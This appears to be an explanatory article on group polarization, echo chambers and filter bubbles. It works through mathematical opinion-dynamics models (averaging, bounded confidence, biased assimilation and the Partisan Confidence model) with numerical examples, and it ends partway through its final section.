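# Echo chambers and group polarization: how discounting outsiders drives opinions to extremes in network models

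## What do group polarization, echo chamber and filter bubble mean?

Group polarization occurs when a like-minded group moves to a more extreme position on the side it already favoured. In *Group Polarization and 12 Angry Men*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes an experiment in Colorado in which liberals who mildly favoured affirmative action came out strongly in favour after discussing it in small groups, while conservatives who began firmly against it ended even more negative. The shift is typically small. On a scale from zero to eight, a group with a median answer of six before discussion usually settles on seven, and a group that starts at three usually settles on two, according to Chicago Booth's *Polarization*.

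Psychologists found group polarization in the 1960s, in experiments on risk-taking, when conventional wisdom held that committees compromise. Sunstein (1999), in *The Law of Group Polarization*, brought the finding into law and political theory. His "law" is that members of a deliberating group predictably move further in the direction they already leaned, though he treats this as a statistical tendency with many exceptions. He worried that if deliberation merely pushes a group further in that direction, there is no systematic reason to think it improves anyone's judgment.

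Mathematicians, engineers and physicists have separately developed models of opinion dynamics, which represent each person's opinion as a number that the person revises after hearing others in a network. Most of these models produce compromise. The model in *Partisan Confidence Model for Group Polarization* (Rahmanian, Etesami and colleagues, 2021) instead produces the Colorado pattern, in which a sufficiently isolated and convinced group drifts toward an extreme.

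### What counts as polarization

Psychologists, political scientists and physicists often mean different things by polarization, so a common scale helps. Let an opinion, written x, be a number from −1 to +1. Its sign shows which side a person takes, its size shows how confident the person is, and 0 is neutral. Someone at +0.3 leans in favour of a policy, and someone at −0.9 is against it and nearly certain. Survey researchers use other scales, such as five answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", or whole numbers from 0 to 10. *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), a long review of the field, lists eight formats. For group polarization, the midpoint matters more than the exact numbers, because "more extreme" has no clear meaning without a neutral point.

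Rahmanian and colleagues chose to treat the size of x as confidence, and they build their model on that choice. On a tax question, +0.3 could just as well mean a firm wish for a small increase, but their scale cannot represent someone who is confident in a moderate view.

The table shows four ways the opinions of six people could be distributed. The third column gives their average distance from neutral, which Starnini and colleagues call extremeness. The last column gives the standard deviation, which measures how far their opinions differ from one another.

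| Situation | Six opinions | Extremeness | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild agreement | +0.2, +0.2, +0.3, +0.3, +0.4, +0.4 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| The same group after group polarization | +0.7, +0.7, +0.8, +0.8, +0.9, +0.9 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| Bi-polarization | −0.9, −0.8, −0.7, +0.7, +0.8, +0.9 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Fragmentation | −0.8, −0.8, 0, 0, +0.8, +0.8 | 0.53 | 0.65 |

Bi-polarization is the split of a population into two opposed camps, and it is what most political scientists mean by "polarization". The bi-polarized group has exactly the same extremeness as the group that polarized together, but ten times the spread. Starnini and colleagues suggest using the spread of a perfectly even distribution of opinions, about 0.58 on this scale, as a rough dividing line between consensus and polarization. By that standard, the group in the second row is close to perfect consensus. A psychologist could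 therefore report strong polarization among its six members where a political scientist would report almost none.

Fragmentation means that opinions fall into several separate clusters. Some researchers count it as a kind of polarization, while others hold that more clusters mean less polarization, because the population no longer splits into two. One way to count clusters, which the field borrowed from political science, takes their sizes into account by dividing 1 by the sum of the squares of each cluster's share of the population. Three equal clusters give 3. Clusters of 80, 10 and 10 percent give only about 1.5, which fits the intuition that such a population mostly agrees.

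Affective polarization is dislike of the opposing camp. It can't be inferred from people's opinions alone, since two voters at −0.1 and +0.1 on every issue may still loathe each other's party. Researchers have to measure it separately, usually with a "feeling thermometer" on which people rate parties and their supporters from 0 to 100.

These phenomena can still contribute to one another. If liberals and conservatives each undergo group polarization, as in Colorado, the population as a whole becomes more bi-polarized. But group polarization doesn't need an opposing camp. A committee or a whole country could drift from +0.3 to +0.8 with nobody on the other side.

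Sunstein defines "extreme" relative to where the group began, so a move from +0.1 to +0.3 counts as group polarization, even though few outsiders would call +0.3 extreme. He also distinguishes a group's announced decision from its members' private opinions afterwards. A unanimity rule can move the decision toward the most stubborn member's position without changing many minds. The models track individual opinions, so evidence about private opinions is more relevant to them than evidence about verdicts or committee decisions.

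### Bubbles, echo chambers and filter bubbles

Models advance in time steps, and in each step people hear one another's opinions and revise their own. The influence weight, w, is how strongly one person's expressed opinion affects another's in one time step. It can differ from pair to pair and be much larger in one direction, as when a columnist influences readers far more than they influence the columnist. In the model of Rahmanian and colleagues, it can also change between steps, because people don't usually talk to the same people every day.

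A bubble is a group whose members influence one another much more than outsiders influence them. Suppose three friends each influence Ana with a weight of 0.2, and three outsiders each influence her with a weight of 0.02. Her friends' total influence on her is 0.6, ten times the outsiders' total of 0.06. If roughly the same is true for each of her friends, the four of them form a bubble. The definition doesn't depend on what the members believe, so a remote village or a submarine crew can be a bubble even if its members disagree.

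An echo chamber is a bubble whose members also share an opinion. A filter bubble, by contrast, is the narrowing of what a person sees by an algorithm, such as the one that ranks a social media feed. The activist Eli Pariser coined the term "filter bubble". A person can be in a filter bubble without belonging to any group, and echo chambers existed long before social media feeds. How common they are online is disputed.

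Authors don't agree on the term "echo chamber" either. *JECHO* (2026), a paper on detecting echo chambers by computer, requires shared opinions, isolation and extreme opinions. That definition may suit a detection program, but it is awkward for studying whether echo chambers make people extreme, because it makes the answer partly true by definition. Some philosophers use the term only where members have learned to discredit outsiders. Isolation and distrust can each occur without the other, so it is better to say "distrust" when distrust is meant.

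The difference between a filter bubble and an echo chamber is easy to miss in network data. For example, suppose eight people form two circles of four, with no ties between the circles, and each person listens to their two neighbours. Four people hold an opinion of +0.5 and four hold an opinion of −0.5.

In one arrangement, each circle has two people at +0.5 sitting side by side and two at −0.5 sitting side by side. Everyone then has one neighbour on each side of the issue, so the average opinion of a person's contacts is 0 for all eight people, and a person's own opinion doesn't predict the opinions they hear. In another arrangement, one circle holds all the +0.5s and the other all the −0.5s. The average opinion of each person's contacts then equals the person's own opinion, a correlation of 1. Only the second network contains echo chambers, although both are fully segregated and have the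 same ties and the same overall distribution of opinions.

Starnini and colleagues use this correlation as their formal test. They average the opinions of the people each person listens to, then check how closely that average tracks the person's own opinion across the population. *Quantifying echo chamber effects in information spreading over political communication networks* (2019) applied the same test to political talk on Twitter and found that users' positions correlated strongly with the average position of their neighbours and with the tweets they received.

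The reverse mistake is to infer echo chambers from a split in opinions alone. *Echo chamber formation sharpened by priority users* (2023) points out that a population can split into two camps even on a well-mixed network, where many ties connect people who disagree. It therefore plots each user's opinion against the average opinion of the accounts that user follows. Two separate clumps, each made up of users who agree with what they read, indicate echo chambers.

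The correlation is informative only when opinions differ. If the whole population has drifted to +0.8 together, there is hardly any variation left to correlate. The correlation in a single snapshot of a network also can't show whether people influenced their contacts until they agreed or picked contacts who already agreed with them. The second process is homophily, the tendency to interact with similar people. Neither process by itself implies that anyone became more extreme.

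### Four responses to another person's opinion

Whether opinions in a bubble become more extreme depends on how people respond to the opinions they hear. Starnini and colleagues start with the simplest case, in which a listener reacts to a single message. They describe the main responses as follows.

Assimilation moves the listener's view toward the message, and distancing moves it away. Directional updating moves it toward the side the message supports, even if the message is milder than the listener's own view. Similarity bias gives more weight to messages close to the listener's own view, and it acts together with one of the other three.

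A numerical example shows how the four rules differ. Suppose the listener's opinion is +0.4 and every message has an influence weight of 0.5. Under the simplest assimilation rule, the listener moves halfway toward the message, and under distancing, the listener moves the same distance away from it. Under directional updating, the listener adds half the message's value to their own opinion. Under similarity bias, the listener assimilates but ignores any message more than 0.5 away.

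| Response of a listener at +0.4 | Hears −0.4 | Hears +0.2 | Hears +0.4 | Hears +0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assimilation | 0.0 | +0.3 | +0.4 | +0.6 |
| Distancing | +0.8 | +0.5 | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| Directional updating | +0.2 | +0.5 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| Assimilation with similarity bias | +0.4 | +0.3 | +0.4 | +0.6 |

The column for +0.2 matters most for group polarization. A milder ally pulls an assimilating listener back toward the middle. The same ally makes a directional listener more convinced: here is one more person on our side. The column for +0.4 shows an even sharper difference. Someone who hears a perfect copy of his or her own opinion has no reason to move under assimilation or distancing, but moves outward under directional updating. Of the three basic responses it is the only one under which agreement alone makes people more extreme. (Taken literally, the rule would soon push people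 past +1, so modellers usually make movement slow down near the ends of the scale.)

The table also shows why experiments on this are hard to interpret. A listener who moves to +0.5 after hearing +0.2 may have found the milder view either off-putting or encouraging, and the number is the same in both cases. If the listener hears −0.4, both assimilation and directional updating move them closer to the middle. Distancing is popular in models of bi-polarization, though there is little evidence for it. In an experiment by Takács and colleagues that the review reproduces, people were more likely to move toward the opinions they saw than away from them.

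Similarity bias affects how much weight a person gives to the people they hear, and is easily confused with homophily, which affects whom they hear. Some models use a hard cut-off, as in the table, and others reduce influence gradually as opinions get further apart. A listener can also discount anyone whose opinion has the opposite sign, however close the two opinions are. Rahmanian and colleagues use this version and combine it with directional updating.

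### Why discussion pushes people outward

Psychologists have two main explanations of group polarization, and Sunstein finds strong experimental support for both.

Persuasive arguments theory explains group polarization by the arguments people share with each other. For example, three people might each know two arguments for a policy and one against, where the argument against is the same for all three but the arguments in favour are all different. After they talk, each knows six arguments in favour and still only one against. Given what they know, all three have good reason to be more confident, and nobody has lied or put pressure on anyone. If anything is at fault, it is the limited pool of arguments the group started with.

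The theory also predicts when the effect should fade or reverse. New arguments from the other side should pull a group back toward the middle, and they do. Opinions on long-debated public issues should be hard to shift because everyone has already heard both sides. Sunstein cites a study in which opposed subgroups moved toward each other least on questions like capital punishment and most on obscure facts like the population of the United States in 1900. He adds that people with extreme positions tend to be more confident, and confident speakers persuade more. Persuasive arguments theory is a reason to expect what the models call directional updating, because an ally with a milder opinion may still know an argument I haven't heard.

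Social comparison theory explains group polarization by how people want to look to others and to themselves. In a group that values boldness, a member wants to be a little bolder than average and assumes they already are. During discussion, the member learns that half the group is at least as bold. Those who find themselves behind become bolder, which raises the average and leaves others behind. People who only wanted to fit in would instead gather around the group's starting average.

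The best evidence for social comparison is that people shift when they merely learn one another's positions, without hearing any reasons. This shift is about half as large as the one discussion produces, and it shows that arguments aren't the only cause of polarization. The experiment doesn't isolate the wish to look good, however, because another person's position is itself information, as Sunstein notes. Someone who learns that five sensible people favour a plan may reasonably like it better.

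A third account, self-categorization theory, overlaps with both. In this theory, people shift their opinions toward their image of a typical group member, and when a group leans one way, that image is more extreme than the group's actual average. This fits the finding that groups polarize more when members feel they share a fate and when a rival group is present. People who dislike the group's direction may also leave, and the average of those who stay then becomes more extreme even though nobody has changed their mind.

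### Groupthink

Rahmanian and colleagues took their inspiration from groupthink, an older and more contested idea. The psychologist Irving Janis introduced it in the early 1970s to explain disastrous decisions by American governments, including the Bay of Pigs invasion and the escalation of the Vietnam War. In *Group think*, he describes it as what happens when "concurrence-seeking becomes so dominant in a cohesive in-group" that members stop appraising the alternatives realistically.

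Janis tied groupthink to a demanding set of preconditions, which *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory* (Rose, 2011) lists in full. The group must be cohesive. It also has organizational faults: insulation from outsiders, a leader who isn't impartial, no methodical procedure for reaching decisions, and members who are too alike. Finally, the group is under stress, for example from an outside threat or a recent failure that has lowered members' self-esteem. Eight symptoms follow. Members believe the group is invulnerable and morally right, explain away warnings, and stereotype outsiders. They censor their own doubts, mistake silence for unanimity, and pressure dissenters, and some appoint themselves "mindguards" who keep unwelcome information out.

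Janis's description of groupthink is vivid, but researchers have never tested it thoroughly. Janis worked from case studies and, according to the British magazine The Psychologist, apparently found experiments and surveys rather sterile. *Twenty Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research* says researchers had examined the theory "in only an extremely limited fashion". Rose counts 24 variables, of which only a few have been adequately tested. Insulation and partial leadership have reasonably good support. Results for cohesion, the central variable, are mixed, partly because Janis never specified how to measure it. The most ambitious experiment Rose covers, with 64 teams of four, supported only two of 23 predictions.

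The psychologist Robert Baron responded in 2005 by dropping most of the preconditions. He had noticed that the symptoms appear in ordinary groups, with no crisis or domineering leader, so he called his version the ubiquity model. Rahmanian and colleagues summarize the three conditions that remain: members identify with the group, so that rejection by it hurts; discussion has produced a group norm that everyone can see; and members doubt their own ability to solve the problem, perhaps because of time pressure or a recent failure. Baron replaced Janis's conditions of cohesion and low self-esteem with identification and self-doubt, and dropped insulation from outsiders.

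Rahmanian and colleagues call group polarization a direct consequence of groupthink, which seems too strong. Groupthink explains why members stop voicing dissent, but silence by itself only brings agreement, which could settle anywhere on the opinion scale. Something else has to push the group toward an extreme, such as an unbalanced pool of arguments or members' wish to take a slightly stronger position than the others. Groups of strangers also polarize in laboratory discussions, without the loyalty Janis thought essential. The main element of groupthink in the Partisan Confidence model is the group's isolation, and on that point the model is consistent with Janis's view rather than Baron's.

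## Is mixing only with similar people enough to make opinions extreme?

Mixing only with similar people does not make opinions extreme in the oldest models of opinion dynamics. A group whose members hear only each other reaches a consensus somewhere between their starting opinions. To produce extreme opinions, modellers have had to add an assumption about how people treat views they disagree with, though this assumption can be surprisingly weak.

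### Averaging

The psychologist John French proposed the basic rule in the 1950s because he wanted a mathematical measure of social power. The statistician Morris DeGroot generalized it in 1974 as a way for experts to pool their probability estimates, and it usually carries his name. In each time step, everyone replaces their opinion with a weighted average of the opinions they hear, including their own:

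xᵢ(t + 1) = wᵢ₁x₁(t) + wᵢ₂x₂(t) + … + wᵢₙxₙ(t)

Here xᵢ(t) is person i's opinion at step t, and wᵢⱼ is the weight of person j's influence on person i. No weight is negative, and the weights for each person i add up to 1. These are called averaging models.

For example, suppose Ana knows Ben, Ben knows Carla, and Ana and Carla have never met. Each of them gives equal weight to their own opinion and the opinions of everyone they know, so Ana gives half to herself and half to Ben, while Ben gives a third to each of the three. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (Proskurnikov and Tempo, 2017) uses this network as an illustration. If Ana, Ben and Carla start with opinions of +0.2, +0.2 and +0.9, their opinions change as follows.

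| Step | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.20 | +0.20 | +0.90 |
| 1 | +0.20 | +0.43 | +0.55 |
| 2 | +0.32 | +0.39 | +0.49 |
| 3 | +0.36 | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| Eventually | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.40 |

No one's opinion can rise above Carla's starting opinion of +0.9, because a weighted average of several numbers can't be larger than the largest of them. After one step the highest opinion is +0.55, so after two steps it is at most +0.55, and so on. For the same reason, the lowest opinion can't fall. This is true regardless of who knows whom or how strongly they influence one another, even if the weights change at every step.

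The final +0.40 is a little below the plain average of the starting opinions because Ben sits in the middle of the network, which gives his starting opinion more weight. The social power French was looking for is the weight of each person's starting opinion in the outcome, which is 3/7 for Ben and 2/7 each for Ana and Carla.

Suppose six people start with opinions between +0.2 and +0.4 and talk only to one another. Under averaging, nobody will ever pass +0.4, however long they talk, so isolation only makes their opinions more alike.

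Averaging can still produce group polarization as Sunstein defines it. If Carla never listens to anyone, Ana and Ben drift to +0.9, and the group's average rises from +0.43 to +0.9. So a real committee's move from 6 to 7 on a scale from zero to eight isn't enough to rule out averaging, since a very persuasive member may have started at 8. Averaging can't explain the shift if members end up beyond everyone's starting point, or if a group moves outward even though its more extreme members have no extra influence.

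### Lasting disagreement

A more obvious problem with averaging is that it produces too much agreement. If people give at least some weight to their own opinions, and at least one person can influence everyone else, directly or through others, the whole network ends up with the same opinion. But real communities can stay divided for decades. Proskurnikov and Tempo call this mismatch Abelson's diversity puzzle, after Robert Abelson, who worked out a continuous-time version of the averaging rule.

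One way to explain lasting disagreement is to assume that some people are stubborn. If Ana stays at +0.2 and Carla at +0.9 whatever they hear, Ben settles halfway between them, at +0.55, and the three never agree.

Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen proposed a milder version in 1990, in which each new opinion is a mixture of the weighted average from DeGroot's rule and the person's own starting opinion. If Ana, Ben and Carla all weight the two equally, they settle near +0.24, +0.31 and +0.70. They end up closer together but still disagree, which looks more like a real committee than unanimity does. Their opinions also stay within the starting range, because both parts of the mixture lie within it.

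In bounded confidence models, similarity bias with a hard cut-off produces lasting disagreement. In the best-known version, by Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause, each person adopts the average of all the opinions within a fixed distance of their own. Suppose five people start at −0.7, −0.5, +0.2, +0.4 and +0.6, and the cut-off is 0.5. After one step, the two people with negative opinions are both at −0.6 and the other three are all at +0.4. The two groups are too far apart to influence each other, so their opinions never change again.

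The two clusters are echo chambers in the sense that the members of each agree and no longer hear outsiders. Yet the most extreme person on each side has become more moderate, from −0.7 to −0.6 and from +0.6 to +0.4. Ignoring outsiders has protected each camp from the other's influence without making either more extreme than its members were at the start. Xia, Ye and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of a Nonlinear Opinion Dynamics Model with Biased Assimilation*, note the same limit for the DeGroot, Friedkin-Johnsen and Hegselmann-Krause models. If everyone starts close to an extreme in these models, the highest final opinion is never above the highest starting one.

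### Homophily and disagreement

Homophily could still matter in some other way, perhaps by driving apart people who disagree. Dandekar, Goel and Lee (2013) tested this idea mathematically in *Biased assimilation, homophily, and the dynamics of polarization*. They define polarization as a property of a process rather than a state of society, and call a process polarizing if it increases disagreement across the network. To measure disagreement, they square the difference in opinion between each pair of connected people, multiply it by the strength of their tie, and add up the results for all ties. They call this sum the network disagreement index.

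With ties of strength 1, Ana, Ben and Carla start with an index of 0.49, all of it from the tie between Ben and Carla. The index falls to 0.07 after one step and 0.02 after two.

Dandekar and colleagues prove that averaging never raises the index in any connected network whose ties are equally strong in both directions, whatever the starting opinions or degree of homophily. This isn't obvious, because everyone updates at the same time and people can overshoot. For example, two friends at +1 and −1 who each fully adopt the other's opinion will swap places forever. Their index stays the same, and the proof amounts to showing that no case does worse than this.

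Homophily slows agreement down under averaging. Suppose two equally large camps hold opposite opinions, and everyone has three friends in their own camp for each friend in the other and gives no weight to their own opinion. The gap between the camps then halves at every step. If everyone instead has 99 friends in their own camp for each friend in the other, the gap shrinks by only 2 percent per step. Such a society could look permanently split to anyone who watched it briefly, even though the camps are slowly converging.

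This index counts only pairs of people who have a tie. Dandekar and colleagues also consider a global index, the sum of squared differences over all pairs, and point out that a single averaging step can raise it. For example, suppose a columnist at +1 never changes her mind and ten other people start at 0. Five of the ten read her and give her half their weight, with the rest going to themselves and to friends among the ten. After one step the five readers are at +0.5. The sum over all pairs rises from 10 to 12.5, because the readers now differ from the non-readers as well as from the columnist. The sum over ties falls by at least half. Under fairly general conditions the increase is temporary, because averaging leads to consensus, where both indices are zero.

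Dandekar, Goel and Lee (2012) note in *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization*, the preprint of the same work, that two hostile factions with hardly any ties between them have a very low network index, although most people would call that society polarized. The index also can't detect group polarization, because disagreement doesn't rise when the members of a bubble move toward an extreme together. The simple argument about the highest starting opinion is therefore more useful than the theorem for judging whether bubbles make people extreme.

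Dandekar and colleagues conclude that homophily alone isn't enough to polarize a society, and they present this as a disagreement with Sunstein, among others. The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because their theorem assumes that people average their opinions with others', and Sunstein doesn't think they do. He explains polarization through persuasive arguments and social comparison.

### Biased assimilation

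Dandekar and colleagues then change the model so that people show biased assimilation, giving more weight to evidence that confirms their opinion than to evidence against it. The researchers took the idea from a 1979 experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper, in which people with opposing views read the same mixed evidence and moved further apart.

Their opinions run from 0 to 1, so neutral is 0.5. To avoid confusion with x, call an opinion on this scale p. An opinion of +0.2 on the scale from −1 to +1 becomes p = 0.6, and +0.6 becomes p = 0.8. A person's next opinion is

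p′ = (w₀p + pᵇS) / (w₀ + pᵇS + (1 − p)ᵇ(T − S))

The terms are as follows:

- w₀ is the weight the person gives to their own current opinion.
- T is the total influence weight of the person's neighbours in the network.
- S is the neighbours' total support for position 1. A neighbour at 0.7 with an influence weight of 1 adds 0.7 to it.
- T − S is their total support for position 0. The same neighbour adds 0.3 to it.
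- pᵇ and (1 − p)ᵇ are the bias. The person multiplies support for position 1 by pᵇ and support for position 0 by (1 − p)ᵇ.

The denominator only keeps the result between 0 and 1. If b is 0, both multipliers are 1 and the rule becomes DeGroot's. If b is 1, someone at 0.8 weights support for their own side four times as heavily as support for the other side (0.8 against 0.2). If b is 2, the ratio is 16 to 1.

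Suppose a person at 0.8 has neighbours who support both sides equally, and gives no weight to their own current opinion except through the bias b. With b = 0 the person moves straight to 0.5, and with b = 0.5 to 0.67. With b = 1 they stay at 0.8, and with b = 2 they move outward to 0.94. Xia and colleagues therefore call bias weak below 1, intermediate at 1 and strong above 1.

In an equivalent description, each person has an urn of red and blue balls, and the share of red balls is their opinion. Under DeGroot's rule, I look at a random ball from a friend's urn, add a ball of that colour to mine, and throw out one of my balls at random. With b = 1, I also look at a random ball from my own urn, and I make the change only if the two colours match. Someone whose urn is mostly red will therefore add a ball for most of the red ones they see and for few of the blue.

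Under this rule, as under directional updating, a mild ally can strengthen a more convinced person's opinion. With b = 1 and no extra weight on their own opinion, someone at 0.8 who hears only from a friend at 0.6 moves to 0.86.

It also matters what people discount. In a variant of the model, people discount *neighbours* who seem different from them and then average whole opinions as usual. The idea is based on Sunstein's "surprising validators", people who can get listeners to consider contrary evidence because they otherwise resemble them. A step of this process can raise Dandekar and colleagues' index because the weights now change along with the opinions, although they state that each step can only lower it. For example, if someone at 0.6 has two friends whose opinions stay fixed at 0.1 and 1, the rule with b = 1 gives the friends weights of 0.42 and 0.60. The person moves to 0.63, and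 the index over the original ties rises from 0.41 to 0.42. Still, the new opinion is an average, so it can't leave the starting range. Unless something else pushes opinions outward, distrusting people who disagree can't make anyone more extreme than the people they still trust.

### One person in fixed surroundings

The rule is simplest to apply to a single person whose surroundings don't react, such as someone who follows the news. Let s be the average support for position 1 in those surroundings. If w₀ is zero, each step raises the person's odds, p/(1 − p), to the power b and then multiplies them by s/(1 − s). A positive w₀ slows the movement but doesn't change its direction.

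When b is above 1, there is a tipping point, which Dandekar and colleagues call the polarization threshold. The threshold divided by one minus the threshold equals s/(1 − s) raised to the power 1/(1 − b). When b = 2, the threshold is 1 − s.

If the surroundings lean slightly against a position, with s = 0.4, the threshold is 0.6. A person who starts at 0.65 moves to 0.70, 0.78, 0.89 and 0.98 in the first four steps and continues toward 1. A person who starts at 0.55 moves to 0.50, 0.40, 0.23 and 0.05 and continues toward 0. They start with nearly the same opinion, in the same surroundings, but become certain of opposite things. The first person hears more opposition than support, so with bias this strong, someone can become an extremist without an echo chamber.

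When b is below 1, the starting opinion doesn't matter in the long run, and the same formula gives the opinion everyone settles on, which is 0.31 for s = 0.4 and b = 0.5. Weakly biased people thus end up on the same side as their surroundings, but with a somewhat more extreme opinion. When b is exactly 1, every step multiplies the odds by the same factor, here 2/3, so everyone ends at 0 unless they started at exactly 1.

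### Two islands

Homophily becomes relevant again when people influence one another. Dandekar and colleagues study two islands of equal size. Everyone has the same number of friends on their own island and a smaller number on the other, and the ratio of the first number to the second is the homophily ratio, h. All ties are equally strong, people give no extra weight to their own opinion, and everyone has the same bias, b. Everyone on one island starts with the same opinion, which is above 0.5, and everyone on the other starts with its mirror image, for example 0.6 and 0.4.

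The outcome depends on b and h:

- If b is at least 1, the islands go to 1 and 0. This is full polarization.
- If b is below 1 but at least 2/(h + 1), they settle at two mirrored opinions short of the extremes and disagree permanently.
- If b is below 2/(h + 1), everyone ends at 0.5.

If people have three friends on their own island for each friend on the other island, h is 3 and the lower boundary is 0.5. The table gives results for islands that start at 0.6 and 0.4.

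| Bias b | First island after one step | Where the islands end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (averaging) | 0.55 | both at 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.58 | both at 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.62 | about 0.97 and 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 1 and 0 |

The "lasting disagreement" at b = 0.7 is close to full polarization, but the islands don't necessarily end up more polarized than they started. If they started at 0.99 and 0.01, they would become slightly more moderate.

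The lower boundary separates cases where small leans shrink from cases where they grow. Suppose the first island leans a little above neutral and the second leans equally far below it. With h = 3, a person on the first island has three friends who share their lean for each friend with the opposite lean, so their friends' average lean is half their own. Bias adds b times the person's own lean. For small leans, the new lean is therefore about 0.5 + b times the old one. This multiplier is 0.8 when b = 0.3, so the lean shrinks at each step, but it rises to 1.2 when b = 0.7, so the lean grows.

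Homophily is not enough by itself, but it can determine whether a weak bias makes opinions extreme. If the bias stays at 0.3 while people sort into more separate groups, raising h from 3 to 9, the friends' average lean becomes 0.8 times the person's own and the total becomes 1.1. Islands that would have agreed at 0.5 instead end near 0.89 and 0.11. When b is 1 or more, any amount of homophily is enough to make opinions extreme.

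Dandekar and colleagues also prove that the islands can polarize fully when starting opinions vary within each island. If b is at least 1, one island goes to 1 and the other to 0 when everyone on the first starts more than 1/(2h) above neutral and everyone on the second starts more than 1/(2h) below it. For h = 3, that means above 0.67 and below 0.33. In a more homophilous network, h is larger, so milder starting opinions are enough.

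### The unstable middle

In the two-island theorem, weakly biased people end up in moderate agreement. Later work shows that this result depends almost entirely on the mirrored starting opinions.

If h = 3 and b = 0.3 as before, but the islands start at 0.6 and 0.39 instead of 0.6 and 0.4, they still approach each other at first. But the population as a whole now leans very slightly toward 0, and that lean grows while the difference between the islands shrinks. After seven steps both islands are below 0.5, and then everyone goes to 0, including the people who started at 0.6.

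When everyone has the same small lean, each person's new lean is about 1 + b times the old one, so it grows for any positive bias b. Xia and colleagues prove that neutral consensus is unstable for every positive bias on any network in which influence can travel from everyone to everyone else, while unanimous agreement on either extreme is stable. They also rarely saw neutral consensus from other starting opinions.

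Chen, Qin and colleagues (2018) prove in *Dynamics of Opinions with Social Biases* that if everyone in a connected network starts on the same side of 0.5, any positive bias drives all of them to the extreme on that side. The network doesn't need islands or any particular shape, and ties can be one-way and change over time, as long as everyone hears somebody at regular intervals. Chen and colleagues also give a minimum speed. Suppose everyone starts at 0.6 or above, the bias b is 0.3, and people give their own opinion as much weight as all their neighbours' together. The largest remaining distance from 1 then shrinks by at least 2.5 percent per step, so everyone passes 0.99 within about 150 steps.

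The six mildly agreeing people in the sealed bubble can never pass +0.4 under averaging, but with any bias at all they become certain. They are equally isolated in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how they respond to one another. Isolation still matters because it keeps out people from the other side, who might otherwise moderate the group's opinions or turn them the other way.

Xia and colleagues also qualify the rest of the two-island theorem. A complete split, with some people at 0 and the others at 1, is unstable if everyone's bias is weak, so a slight disturbance is enough to upset it. The split is stable on two islands if b is at least 1. If b is above 1, it is stable even when everyone is tied to everyone else, provided each side has at least two members, so strong bias can keep a society polarized without homophily. In their simulations, however, strongly biased people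 polarized on many kinds of network but not on a chain or on a star, where everyone's only tie is to one central person.

The finding of permanent disagreement between weakly biased islands is more robust than the finding of neutral consensus. Xia and colleagues simulated two islands of 50 people, each person with four friends at home and two on the other island. Biases ranged from 0.8 to 0.9, and starting opinions were slightly asymmetric, below 0.2 on one island and around 0.8 on the other. The islands settled close to 0 and 1 and stayed there. When biases were spread between 0 and 1 and starting opinions were random, either everyone moved to the same extreme or most people ended up near one of the two extremes, with a few in between. The closer the biases were to 0, the more often everyone moved to the same extreme. Weak bias is thus more likely to produce a population that agrees on an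 extreme opinion than two opposing camps, and an index of disagreement would show no disagreement in such a population.

Xia and colleagues suggest that efforts against polarization could start with people's bias rather than the network's structure. Their mathematical results support this for full polarization, which is unstable when bias is weak. Reducing bias helps less in a like-minded bubble, where lowering the bias parameter b from 0.7 to 0.3 slows the drift but doesn't change where it ends.

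Other researchers have varied the rule itself. In *Dynamics of coupled implicit and explicit opinions* (2023), people's private opinions can differ from the ones they state. There are again three ranges of bias, but with strong bias private opinions polarize while people publicly conform, so a survey of stated opinions would miss the split. In *Geometric opinion exchange polarizes in every dimension*, Alidou, Baligács and Hazła (2025) study people with opinions on several topics at once. Two people move closer if their opinions agree overall and further apart if they disagree overall. They prove that the population divides into two groups with exactly opposite views, however many topics there are. Their version of biased assimilation relies on distancing, however, which makes it a weaker guide to real groups than the proof might suggest.

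It is also uncertain whether Dandekar and colleagues' own rule is a good guide. If everyone in a group starts at 6 on a scale from zero to eight, with b = 0.3 and no extra weight on their own opinions, the rule moves them to 6.9 after two steps. That is very close to the shift from 6 to 7 typical of real discussions, but the match is weak evidence because b and the number of steps can both be chosen to fit. After ten steps the same group is practically at 8. Under the rule, any shared leaning, however mild, keeps growing until it reaches the end of the scale, so even a group that starts barely above neutral gets there if it keeps talking.

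## How does discounting outsiders push a bubble toward an extreme?

In the Partisan Confidence model, a group can drift to an extreme without discounting anyone, because members who agree make one another more confident. The discount matters only because it keeps people on the other side from disrupting this process. Rahmanian and colleagues therefore present two versions of the model, a "lite" one without the discount and a full one with it.

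### A pull toward the end of the scale

Someone who hears an opinion of +0.5 moves toward +0.5 under averaging, but toward +1 in the Partisan Confidence model. The sign of the speaker's opinion determines which end of the scale the listener moves toward, and its size, the speaker's confidence, determines how strongly. Rahmanian and colleagues suggest interpreting the size as the intensity of emotion that passes from speaker to listener.

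The lite version is

xᵢ(t + 1) = xᵢ + Σ wᵢⱼ |xⱼ| (sgn(xⱼ) − xᵢ)

The sum runs over everyone other than person i, and the opinions on the right are those at step t. The term sgn(xⱼ) is +1 if the speaker is in favour, −1 if against and 0 if neutral. The influence weights on each listener add up to at most 1, so no one's opinion can overshoot the end of the scale. The averaging rule in the same notation is xᵢ + Σ wᵢⱼ (xⱼ − xᵢ).

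Suppose Ana's opinion is at +0.3. She hears Ben, a member of her bubble, who is at +0.5 and has an influence weight of 0.3. She also hears an outsider at −0.8 with a weight of 0.05.

| Rule | Pull from Ben | Pull from the outsider | Ana's new opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.3 × (0.5 − 0.3) = +0.060 | 0.05 × (−0.8 − 0.3) = −0.055 | +0.305 |
| Lite version | 0.3 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.3) = +0.105 | 0.05 × 0.8 × (−1 − 0.3) = −0.052 | +0.353 |
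| Full version, d = 0.4 | +0.105 | 0.4 × (−0.052) = −0.021 | +0.384 |

In the last row, Ana gives the outsider 40 percent of the normal weight. More than half of the difference between the first and last rows already appears in the lite version, and nearly all of that part comes from Ben.

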